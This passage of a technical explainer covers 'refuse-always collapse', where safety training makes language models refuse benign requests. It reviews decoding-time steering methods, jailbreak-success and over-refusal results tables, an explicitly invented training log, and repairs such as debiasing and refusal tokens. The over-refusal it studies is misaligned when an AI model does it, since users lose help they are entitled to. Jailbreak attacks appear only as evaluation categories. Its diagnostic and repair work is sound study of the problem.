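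Prifti and colleagues' protocol also gives the agents a limited number of attempts to repair the work when a warning prevents agreement. If those attempts fail, a person decides. A chat service could similarly have the policy redraft an answer before refusing.

### Selecting one token at a time

#### Ranking the next token

A scorer can also act before the policy has finished a response. Suppose the policy gives "First" a probability of 0.60 as the opening word of its knife-sharpening answer, and gives the refusal token "Sorry" 0.05. A service adds a weight w times the safety score to the logarithm of each probability and picks the highest total. "Sorry" wins if:

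$$w\,\big[s(\text{Sorry}) - s(\text{First})\big] > \ln\frac{0.60}{0.05} = \ln 12 \approx 2.48$$

A weight of 5 multiplied by a score gap of 0.5 gives 2.5, which is just enough to change the choice to "Sorry". The scorer has to do this only once, because after "Sorry" the policy is already likely to continue with "I can't help with that". As explained earlier, a gap of 0.5 is more plausible for an opening like this than for a finished response.

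*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) describes two common ways to use such scores in token selection. One, used by several methods, is to multiply each token's probability by exp(λV), where V is the token's safety score, and then sample from the result. This has the same form as the KL formula for training, with λ in place of 1/β. If every other token scores 0.5 below "Sorry", the probability of "Sorry" rises from 5% to 39% at λ = 5 and 89% at λ = 10.

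A method called ARGS instead adds w times the score to the probability and picks the token with the highest total. With a gap of 0.5, it picks "Sorry" over "First" once w exceeds 1.1. Einbinder and colleagues tested ARGS with weights up to 2.

#### Filtering tokens instead of ranking them

Value-filtered decoding, the method that Einbinder and colleagues propose, applies a threshold to each token. Its score is the probability that the finished response will be safe if the policy continues from that token without intervention. The procedure has four steps:

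1. The policy draws K possible next tokens from its usual probabilities.
2. A small classifier, which reads the policy's internal state, estimates the score of each.
3. The service accepts the first token that scores at least c.
4. If none does, it accepts the token with the highest score.

A refusal bonus has no effect when ordinary tokens pass the threshold. With c = 0.5, "First" at 0.90 and "Sorry" at 1.49 both pass, and "Sorry" keeps its original probability. If the classifier under-rates good answers and gives "First" 0.40, the service rejects it and is more likely to choose "Sorry". The bonus matters again in step 4, where the service chooses by score alone.

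The method limits how often the filter interferes with a response that would have been safe anyway. Consider a prompt to which the policy responds safely 98% of the time, with c = 0.5. Whenever the true score falls below 0.5, the response has more than an even chance of ending unsafe. Only 2% of responses end unsafe, so the score can fall that low in at most 4% of them, and at most half of those would have ended safely. In general, if the policy is safe with probability p:

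$$P(\text{filter intervenes}\mid \text{response would be safe}) \le \frac{c}{1-c}\cdot\frac{1-p}{p}$$

For this prompt, the limit is about 2% at c = 0.5, 8% at c = 0.8 and 18% at c = 0.9.

The guarantee requires true probabilities, which no classifier supplies. Einbinder and colleagues therefore test the filter on a separate set of safe responses and choose c so that the filter interferes with at most a chosen share, α, of them. In their experiments, the actual share closely followed α.

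This share differs from the benign refusal rate because an intervention may change only one word, and refusals count as safe responses. Refusals pass the filter easily, so if the test set contains many of them, the overall share can be low even when the filter often interferes with full answers. To control over-refusal, a builder should set c using full answers to benign prompts and separately check the benign prompts that sound alarming.

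A judge model rated the share of harmless responses on three datasets. The comparison method, controlled decoding, reweights tokens by exp(λV).

| Dataset | No intervention | Controlled decoding | Value filter | Allowed interference with safe responses (α) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 84% | 90.5% | 93.5% | 45% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 76% | 79.5% | 93.5% | 85% |
| BeaverTails | 86% | 88.5% | 92.5% | 65% |

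The filter did better on all three, but the last column shows that these settings let it alter 45% to 85% of the responses that were already safe. Stricter limits would preserve more of these responses but remove less harm.

Einbinder and colleagues also added random noise to the scores, and the filter remained ahead in 14 of 15 comparisons, including the three without noise. Random noise is a gentler test than a systematic fault, which can push every answer on one topic below the threshold. Llama-3.1-8B both labeled the classifier's training data and judged the results, which may make the method look better than it is.

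#### Accumulating risk over several branches

A token filter can react to a single alarming word, such as "kill" in an answer about stopping a Linux process. Tan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating Inference Time Alignment with Sequence-level Risk Accumulation*, try to avoid this by tracking risk over the whole response. Their method, SEAT, writes several versions, or branches, in parallel, four by default. At each step t, it adds up the probability of the possible next tokens, counting each in proportion to how unsafe a reward model rates it. It then smooths this risk, U, over time:

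$$U_t=\sum_v p_t(v)\,\big(1-s_t(v)\big),\qquad R_t=\rho R_{t-1}+(1-\rho)\,U_t$$

Here p is the policy's probability for token v, s is the token's safety score, and ρ controls how slowly the running risk R changes. With ρ = 0.8, a single step with a risk of 0.9 among steps at 0.05 raises R to only 0.22. If every step has a risk of 0.9, R passes 0.5 at the fourth. Because of this smoothing, a harmful detail that takes only one or two tokens, such as the name of a chemical, may barely raise R.

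SEAT turns R into a safety score with two parts:

$$S = w_{\text{abs}}\,e^{-\gamma_{\text{abs}}R} + w_{\text{rel}}\,e^{-\gamma_{\text{rel}}(R-\mu)/\sigma}$$

The absolute part depends only on the branch's own risk. The relative part compares that risk with the mean (μ) and standard deviation (σ) across all branches. SEAT refuses if every branch falls below a threshold at the same step. Otherwise, it returns the branch with the highest final score.

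Tan and colleagues tested SEAT against four kinds of jailbreak attack and on harmless prompts from XSTest and OR-Bench. The table gives their results for Vicuna-7B, including those for an earlier method, SafeDecoding, and for versions of SEAT with parts removed.

| Method | Successful attacks (range over four kinds) | XSTest safe prompts refused | OR-Bench prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAT | 0–6% | 3% | 9% |
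| Without the relative part | 2–10% | 41% | 65% |
| Without token probabilities | 12–26% | 15% | 28% |
| Without smoothing or the relative part | 0–4% | 93% | 85% |
| SafeDecoding | 0–4% | 62% | 100% |

The version in the fourth row comes close to refuse-always collapse on prompts that sound alarming, even though its policy and reward model are unchanged. A test containing only attacks would have ranked this version above the full method.

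The relative part probably reduces refusals because the least risky branch is never riskier than average, so its relative term is at least 1 before weighting. This helps keep one branch above the refusal threshold even when all of them look somewhat risky. The absolute part is still necessary. When Tan and colleagues removed it along with the smoothing, SEAT could no longer refuse, and 64% to 82% of attacks succeeded.

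SEAT worked less well on Llama 2, which refused 10% of the XSTest prompts and 26% of the OR-Bench prompts, while 2% to 8% of attacks succeeded. Four other models using SEAT refused 2% to 15% of the harmless prompts. Most of these models date from 2023, and the attacks weren't designed to exploit SEAT's smoothing.

SEAT can still choose a refusal as its final branch if the scorer rates refusals too highly. If each of four branches refuses a benign prompt 2% of the time and refusals always score as safest, SEAT will return a refusal about 8% of the time, as in best-of-4. The published benign refusal rates may omit some failures, because Tan and colleagues detected refusals by keyword, which misses evasive replies like the earlier one about football.

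## Recognising the collapse during a run and repairing it

A collapsing policy earns a steadily higher safety reward, so the usual training curve doesn't reveal the problem. A builder can catch it early by testing the policy on benign prompts throughout the run. The right repair depends on whether the scorer rates refusals too highly, because a policy can also learn to refuse too much with a sound scorer or with no scorer.

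### What to log

| Signal | Warning sign | What else can cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate on a fixed set of held-out benign prompts | It rises by more than chance would explain | A change in the refusal detector or the sampling settings |
| Safety reward, and helpfulness on benign prompts | Safety rises while helpfulness falls | Brief or careless answers that don't refuse |
| Length and variety of responses to benign prompts | Responses become short and open with the same words | A reward that favours brief answers |
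| Share of benign GRPO groups in which every response refuses | It keeps rising | Harmful prompts with a benign label |

The refusal rate on held-out harmless prompts is the most direct of these signals. The set should stay the same for the whole run and include both plain prompts and ones that sound alarming, with refusals counted separately for each. The builder also needs the refusal rate on harmful prompts. If only that rate rises, training is working, but if all three rates rise together, the policy is refusing more of everything.

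A model can become more likely to refuse before any refusal appears in a test. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* measured this likelihood by adding up the probabilities that a model gave to a fixed list of refusals. During supervised fine-tuning (training a model to imitate example responses) of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the total reached about 10% for a request to describe how a hurricane forms, although the model's general ability and response quality held up. A test that always takes the most probable response could easily miss this. GRPO samples its responses, so with a 10% chance of refusing, 57% of groups of eight would contain at least one refusal, which a faulty scorer could reward.

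Short responses alone are weak evidence of collapse, because in Lee and colleagues' runs Llama's answers became much shorter even as it refused fewer harmless prompts. Logging the share of responses to harmless prompts that open with the same five words helps distinguish brief answers from refusals.

The share of all-refusal groups is a late sign of collapse. If a policy refuses each benign prompt half the time, only 0.4% of eight-response groups will be all refusals. The share rises to 17% at a refusal rate of 80% and to 66% at 95%. Real refusals cluster on certain prompts, so the share will rise somewhat earlier than this calculation suggests. It is still worth logging because it measures how much of the benign training data no longer contributes to learning. GRPO's advantages are zero when every response in a group refuses and gets the same score.

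### An invented run

The log below is invented. Every 50 steps, the builder tests the policy on 300 plain benign prompts, 300 benign prompts that sound alarming, and a set of harmful prompts.

| Step | Safety reward | Helpfulness | Plain benign refused | Alarming benign refused | Harmful refused | Median length (tokens) | All-refusal benign groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 1% | 6% | 82% | 310 | 0% |
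| 50 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 1% | 9% | 88% | 305 | 0% |
| 100 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 2% | 17% | 92% | 290 | 1% |
| **150** | **0.95** | **0.70** | **4%** | **31%** | **95%** | **262** | **4%** |
| 200 | 0.97 | 0.58 | 15% | 58% | 97% | 190 | 14% |
| 250 | 0.99 | 0.31 | 62% | 90% | 99% | 64 | 48% |
| 300 | 0.99 | 0.12 | 97% | 99% | 100% | 28 | 93% |

Before the run, the builder set two limits. Training stops if the plain refusal rate rises 3 percentage points above its starting value, or if the alarming rate is more than 10 points above its starting value at two checks in a row. The run reaches both limits at step 150, so the builder should stop it there.

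The first clear warning was a rise in refusals on the alarming prompts. The refusal rate was up 3 points at step 50, which could be chance, but up 11 points at step 100, about four times the standard error. By then, helpfulness had hardly moved and response length had fallen by only 6%. There was never a warning in the safety reward, and a builder who picked the checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy) with the highest safety reward would have picked a collapsed one.

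### Finding the cause

The main check is to rescore the run's own responses:

1. Collect the benign prompts that the latest checkpoint refuses, and a similar number that it still answers.
2. Pair a refusal of each prompt with a full answer. The refusals should come from the latest checkpoint where possible, and the answers can come from the starting model. Have a person check that the answers are correct and harmless.
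3. Score both responses with the run's scorer, using the same format and length limit as in training. Then calculate the whole reward, including any helpfulness term or penalty.
4. Compare the refusal's lead on the prompts that the policy refuses with its lead on those it still answers.
5. If the reward depends on labels for the prompts, check the labels on similar training prompts.

| Result of rescoring | Likely cause | Where to start |
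|---|---|---|
| Refusals lead by a similar amount on nearly all prompts | Constant refusal bonus | Subtract the bonus, then retrain the scorer |
| Refusals lead mainly on the prompts that the policy refuses | The scorer under-rates some good answers | Retrain the scorer |
| Refusals and answers tie | The reward gives no reason to answer | Add helpfulness to the reward |
| Answers lead, but the policy refuses anyway | Refusal has spread from harmful prompts | Change the training prompts or method |

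The last row describes Lee and colleagues' Qwen2.5 runs. A collapse can also have more than one cause. If refusals score higher than other responses on some refused prompts and lower on others, the builder can correct the scorer, repeat a short part of the training and see how much over-refusal remains.

Rescoring gives only a rough indication of whether the scorer adds a constant bonus to refusals or rates answers too low, because it uses whichever prompts the run happened to refuse. The paired scorer test described earlier gives a fuller diagnosis.

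### How refusals spread without a faulty scorer

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* estimated how strongly training on one prompt affects a model's behaviour on others by comparing the prompts' gradients, which show how training on each prompt would change the model's parameters. Toxic prompts and benign prompts that sound toxic had similar gradients, and they remained roughly as similar during supervised fine-tuning. Refusal rates on the two kinds of prompt therefore rose together.

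Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, looked for the parts of harmful prompts that lead a model to refuse benign ones too. A request for help making a fake testimonial video includes harmless parts, such as asking for help and making a video. If training always pairs such prompts with a refusal, the model can learn to link these harmless parts, which the paper calls refusal triggers, with refusing.

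One test used GPT-4o to rewrite harmful training prompts so that only the harmless parts remained. A version of Llama 3 without safety training refused 3.6% of the rewritten prompts before fine-tuning, and all of them after fine-tuning on harmful prompts alone. When benign examples carried 80% of the weight in training, it still refused 71.4%. That figure fell to 45.4% when GPT-4o reworded the prompts more loosely and dropped several details.

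Xue and colleagues also produced something close to refuse-always collapse without a scorer or reward. They fine-tuned the same Llama model on harmful prompts paired with refusals, plus about 22,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca. It then refused 95.8% of school mathematics problems, 99.1% of database questions and 57.2% of everyday chat prompts. The team detected refusals by keyword, but the same method had found almost none on the mathematics and database questions before training, so it can't explain the result.

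In a reinforcement learning run with a rule-based reward and the same Alpaca data, the policy refused none of the mathematics problems and 2.1% of the database questions, but its refusal rate on OR-Bench-Hard rose from 16.8% to 98.5%. A builder who tested only plain prompts would have missed the problem. The rescoring check applies to rule-based rewards too, because a written rule can favour refusals as easily as a learned scorer can.

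Correct labels on the benign prompts don't necessarily prevent the spread. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, from October 2026, explains this with the gap between the log-probabilities of refusing and answering a benign prompt. After one small training step on harmful prompts, that gap changes by about:

$$\Delta\,[\log p(\text{refusal})-\log p(\text{answer})]\;\approx\;\eta\,\langle\, g_{\text{refusal}}-g_{\text{answer}},\ \bar g_{\text{harmful}}\rangle$$

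Here η is the step size, ḡ_harmful is the combined gradient from the harmful prompts, and the other two are the gradients for training the model to refuse or to answer the benign prompt. The angle brackets measure how much two gradients point the same way. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the harmful gradients closely resembled each other and pointed more towards refusing the benign prompts that sound alarming than towards answering them. Each step on harmful prompts can therefore make the model more likely to refuse a benign prompt, even though that prompt is labelled correctly.

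The paper also found that harmful prompts and benign prompts that sound alarming looked distinct at a middle layer of the model but overlapped in later layers. This evidence is weaker because it comes from looking at two-dimensional plots of the model's internal state.

#### Training methods that limit the spread

Each of these studies proposes a remedy. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* adds a stage called contrastive refinement before safety training. This stage trains the model to represent 500 toxic prompts differently from 250 prompts that only sound toxic, and leaves the later layers unchanged. Xue and colleagues replaced the Alpaca data with 248 benign examples built from the refusal triggers. GOAL, the method in the October 2026 paper, trains on harmful, plain and alarming prompts together. It removes any part of the alarming prompts' gradients that lies along the main harmful directions,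 and also trains the model to represent harmful and alarming prompts differently.

The table compares each remedy with training that used similar harmful examples but not the remedy.

| Remedy and model | OR-Bench prompts refused | Harmful prompts with a failed defence |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive refinement, Qwen2.5-7B | 66% → 29% | 5% → 6% |
| Contrastive refinement, Llama-3-8B | 41% → 15% | 7% → 9% |
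| Trigger-based data, Llama 3 with a rule-based reward | 98% → 57% | 8% → 25% |
| GOAL, Llama-2-7B-Chat | 34% → 23% | 4% → 4% |
| GOAL, Gemma-7B | 42% → 30% | 4% → 3% |

The studies used different harmful prompts and judges, so the rows can't be used to rank the methods. Trigger-based data sharply reduced over-refusal but let through three times as many harmful prompts. Some of that increase may be harmless, because Xue and colleagues counted any response without a refusal phrase as a failure, and a safe redirection may not contain such a phrase. Contrastive refinement lowered the quality of ordinary answers. For the two models in the table, a judge preferred the refined model's answers to the unrefined model's only about 46% of the time.

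### Repairs, from cheap to costly

| Repair | What it changes | More training needed? | Does the scorer's fault remain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the measured bonus | Reward or selection rule | Only if the policy has already learned from the bonus | Yes, but the subtraction offsets it |
| Debiased inference | The policy's choice of its first tokens | No | Yes |
| Adaptive contrastive decoding | The policy's choice of its first tokens | No | Yes |
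| [refuse] control token | The threshold for refusing | Yes, in advance | Yes |
| Fine-tuning on better examples | The policy | Yes, briefly | Yes |
| New scorer and restart | Scorer and policy | Yes | No, if the new scorer passes the paired test |

If a faulty scorer stays in use as a filter or a reward, it can undo any repair made only to the policy.

#### Subtracting the refusal bonus

If the paired test finds a constant bonus, the builder can subtract it from the score of every refusal. In the running example, with β = 0.1 and a starting refusal rate of 2% on both prompts, this lowers the refusal rate from 88% to 4.8% on the benign prompt, but only from 99.99% to 98.2% on the harmful one. These figures come from the KL formula, not an experiment.

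The subtraction depends on a detector that recognises refusals. If the scorer also gives its bonus to evasive replies, like the one about football, and the detector misses them, the policy can get a higher reward by evading than by refusing openly.

#### Debiased inference

Tran, Wachi and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability Mitigation for Safety-Aligned Language Models via Debiasing*, found that safety training can make refusal tokens more likely whatever the prompt is. Their method, token-level safety-debiased inference, measures this general lean with meaningless text and removes it:

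1. The builder assembles 500 random prompts of 10 to 40 tokens, each with a random opening for the response.
2. The safety-trained model and the model it started from both process this text. For each of the first 20 response positions, the builder averages the difference between the two models' logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens.
3. When the trained model answers a real user, the service subtracts that average from its logits at the same position.

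In symbols, with f for the logits and i for the position:

$$b_i=\mathrm{mean}\big[f_{\text{trained}}-f_{\text{start}}\big]_{\text{random text}},\qquad p(\text{next token})=\mathrm{softmax}\big(f_{\text{trained}}-b_i\big)$$

Suppose the measured lean towards "Sorry" is 3 and the average for all other tokens is 0. Subtracting 3 from the logit of "Sorry" divides its odds by about 20. On a benign prompt, the probability of "Sorry" falls from 50% to 4.7%, while on a harmful prompt it falls only from 99.9% to 98%. The method works best when the policy still separates the two kinds of prompt.

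This method should detect a constant refusal bonus, because the bonus favours refusing on meaningless prompts as much as on real ones. If a scorer instead under-rates answers about knives, the fault would show up much less on random text, so the correction would miss most of it.

Tran and colleagues tested the correction on a 7-billion-parameter model trained on ranked pairs of responses. GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to an earlier version's 59% of the time before the correction and 67% of the time after it. In every setting, fewer responses to harmless prompts contained refusal phrases, and the safety scores stayed high. Some responses no longer contained an apology but were still unhelpful.

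The team also removed nearly 2,000 training examples whose responses opened with refusal phrases, but a similar lean appeared after training, so filtering the data this way may not be enough. None of the models had collapsed, so the experiment doesn't show how well the correction would work on a policy that refuses everything.

#### Adaptive contrastive decoding

*Please refuse to answer me!* (Qi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's own refusals to correct it. At each of the first few tokens, the method runs the model with and without a system prompt that tells it to refuse. The difference between the two sets of logits identifies the tokens that lead to refusal.

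The method then makes those tokens more or less likely. It strengthens refusal if the top token under the refusal prompt is also the model's top token without the prompt, and the model is nearly as confident without it. Otherwise it weakens refusal. The table shows results averaged across Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen3.

| Method | Alarming benign prompts refused | Malicious prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
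| No change | 29.5% | 99.5% |
| Always strengthen refusal | 48.0% | 99.9% |
| Always weaken refusal | 14.8% | 97.5% |
| Adaptive | 19.2% | 99.6% |

Always weakening refusal raises the share of malicious prompts that the model doesn't refuse from 0.5% to 2.5%, and the adaptive rule avoids this. Qi and colleagues report a gain of 0.13 percentage points on malicious prompts, while the averages in their results table give 0.07, but both are too small to matter. The method added only 2% to 5% to the time per token.

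The adaptive rule would probably fail after a full collapse. A policy that refuses a request for a soup recipe with near certainty makes the same first choice with and without the refusal prompt, so the rule would strengthen the refusal. This prediction follows from the rule itself and is not based on an experiment.

#### The [refuse] control token

An older approach builds an adjustable threshold into the policy. Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, fine-tuned Llama 3 on responses that began with a control token, either [refuse] or [respond]. The model learned to predict the right token before writing the rest. During use, an operator sets a threshold T, and the response opens with [refuse] only if the model gives that token a probability above T.

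Raising the threshold T reduces both mistaken and correct refusals, so the operator only moves along the threshold curve described earlier. Jain and colleagues got a better curve when they added about 1,000 benign examples that resembled the roughly 10,000 refused ones. They also trained separate tokens for different reasons to refuse, which lets an operator reduce refusals in one category without changing the others.

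A threshold on the probability of the [refuse] token can help after a constant refusal bonus, because the bonus doesn't change how prompts rank by that probability. If [refuse] has a probability of 97% on benign prompts and 99.9% on harmful ones, a threshold of 99% still separates them. A threshold can't correct a policy that gives [refuse] a higher probability on a harmless question than on a dangerous one. The builder also has to train the model to use the token before the collapse occurs.

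#### Fine-tuning on better examples

Developers can repair a policy that over-refuses by training it briefly on good answers. The October 2026 paper includes a plain version of this as a comparison for GOAL, using 200 harmful prompts, 200 ordinary ones and 100 benign ones that sound alarming. Llama-2-7B-Chat's refusals on OR-Bench-Hard fell from 74% to 34%. Its share of unsafe responses stayed at 4% on one safety test and rose from 0.2% to 2.1% on another. Gemma-7B's refusals on OR-Bench-Hard rose from 38% to 42%.

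The wording of the refusals in the training data also matters. *Refuse without Refusal* split each safe response into a refusal statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that", and a rationale explaining the danger. It fine-tuned base models on 256 safety examples and 1,024 ordinary instructions, varying only the form of the safe responses. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Safe responses in training | XSTest safe prompts answered | Harmful prompts answered (AdvBench) | Harmful prompts answered (MaliciousInstruct) |
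|---|---|---|---|
| Statement, then rationale | 39% | 2% | 2% |
| Rationale, then statement | 60% | 2% | 4% |
| Rationale only | 71% | 2% | 6% |
| Rationale only, naming the requested action | 80% | 4% | 5% |

Removing the statement nearly doubled the share of safe prompts the model answered, though the model did slightly worse on one test of harmful prompts. Repetition seems to explain part of the problem, because the model answered only 44% of the safe prompts when the rationales all began with "Thank you for asking!", which is not a refusal.

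Another test linked the effect to particular words. The researchers added refusal statements only to training responses whose prompts contained "shoot". The model then answered 72% of harmless prompts containing that word, down from 88%. The rates for "drug", "kill" and "steal" stayed the same or changed by 2 points, but the rate for prompts about money fell by 18 points.

These models started without safety training, so the results are evidence about how to prepare a policy before reinforcement learning. If the reward then comes from a scorer with a refusal bonus, the policy can learn to apologise again.

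#### Retraining the scorer and restarting

Correcting the scorer and resuming the same run can work if the builder stops early. At step 150 of the invented log, the policy still answers 96% of plain prompts and 69% of alarming ones, so most groups contain answers that a corrected scorer can reward.

Repair is much harder by step 300, because few groups still contain an answer. If each training step covers 64 benign prompts with a group of eight responses each, and the refusal rate is 99.9%, a group containing an answer appears only about once every two steps. Recovery is possible, but it may be slow, and the few remaining answers may be poor. The KL penalty helps only if its reference is still the original model. If the builder replaced the reference with a later copy of the policy during the run, the penalty may keep the policy close to refusing.

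Restarting from an earlier checkpoint avoids this. In the invented run, the best choice is step 50, the last check at which neither benign refusal rate differed from its starting value by more than chance would explain. The probability of refusing can rise before any refusals appear, so the builder should also compare its value at step 50 with its value at step 0, and restart from step 0 if it has clearly risen.

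The corrected scorer has to pass the paired test on new prompts before the restart, because restarting with the old scorer would probably cause the same collapse. Rescoring the refusals and answers saved from the failed run is a useful extra check. The builder should then test the policy more often, for example every 10 steps, until the new run has passed the point where the first one went wrong.
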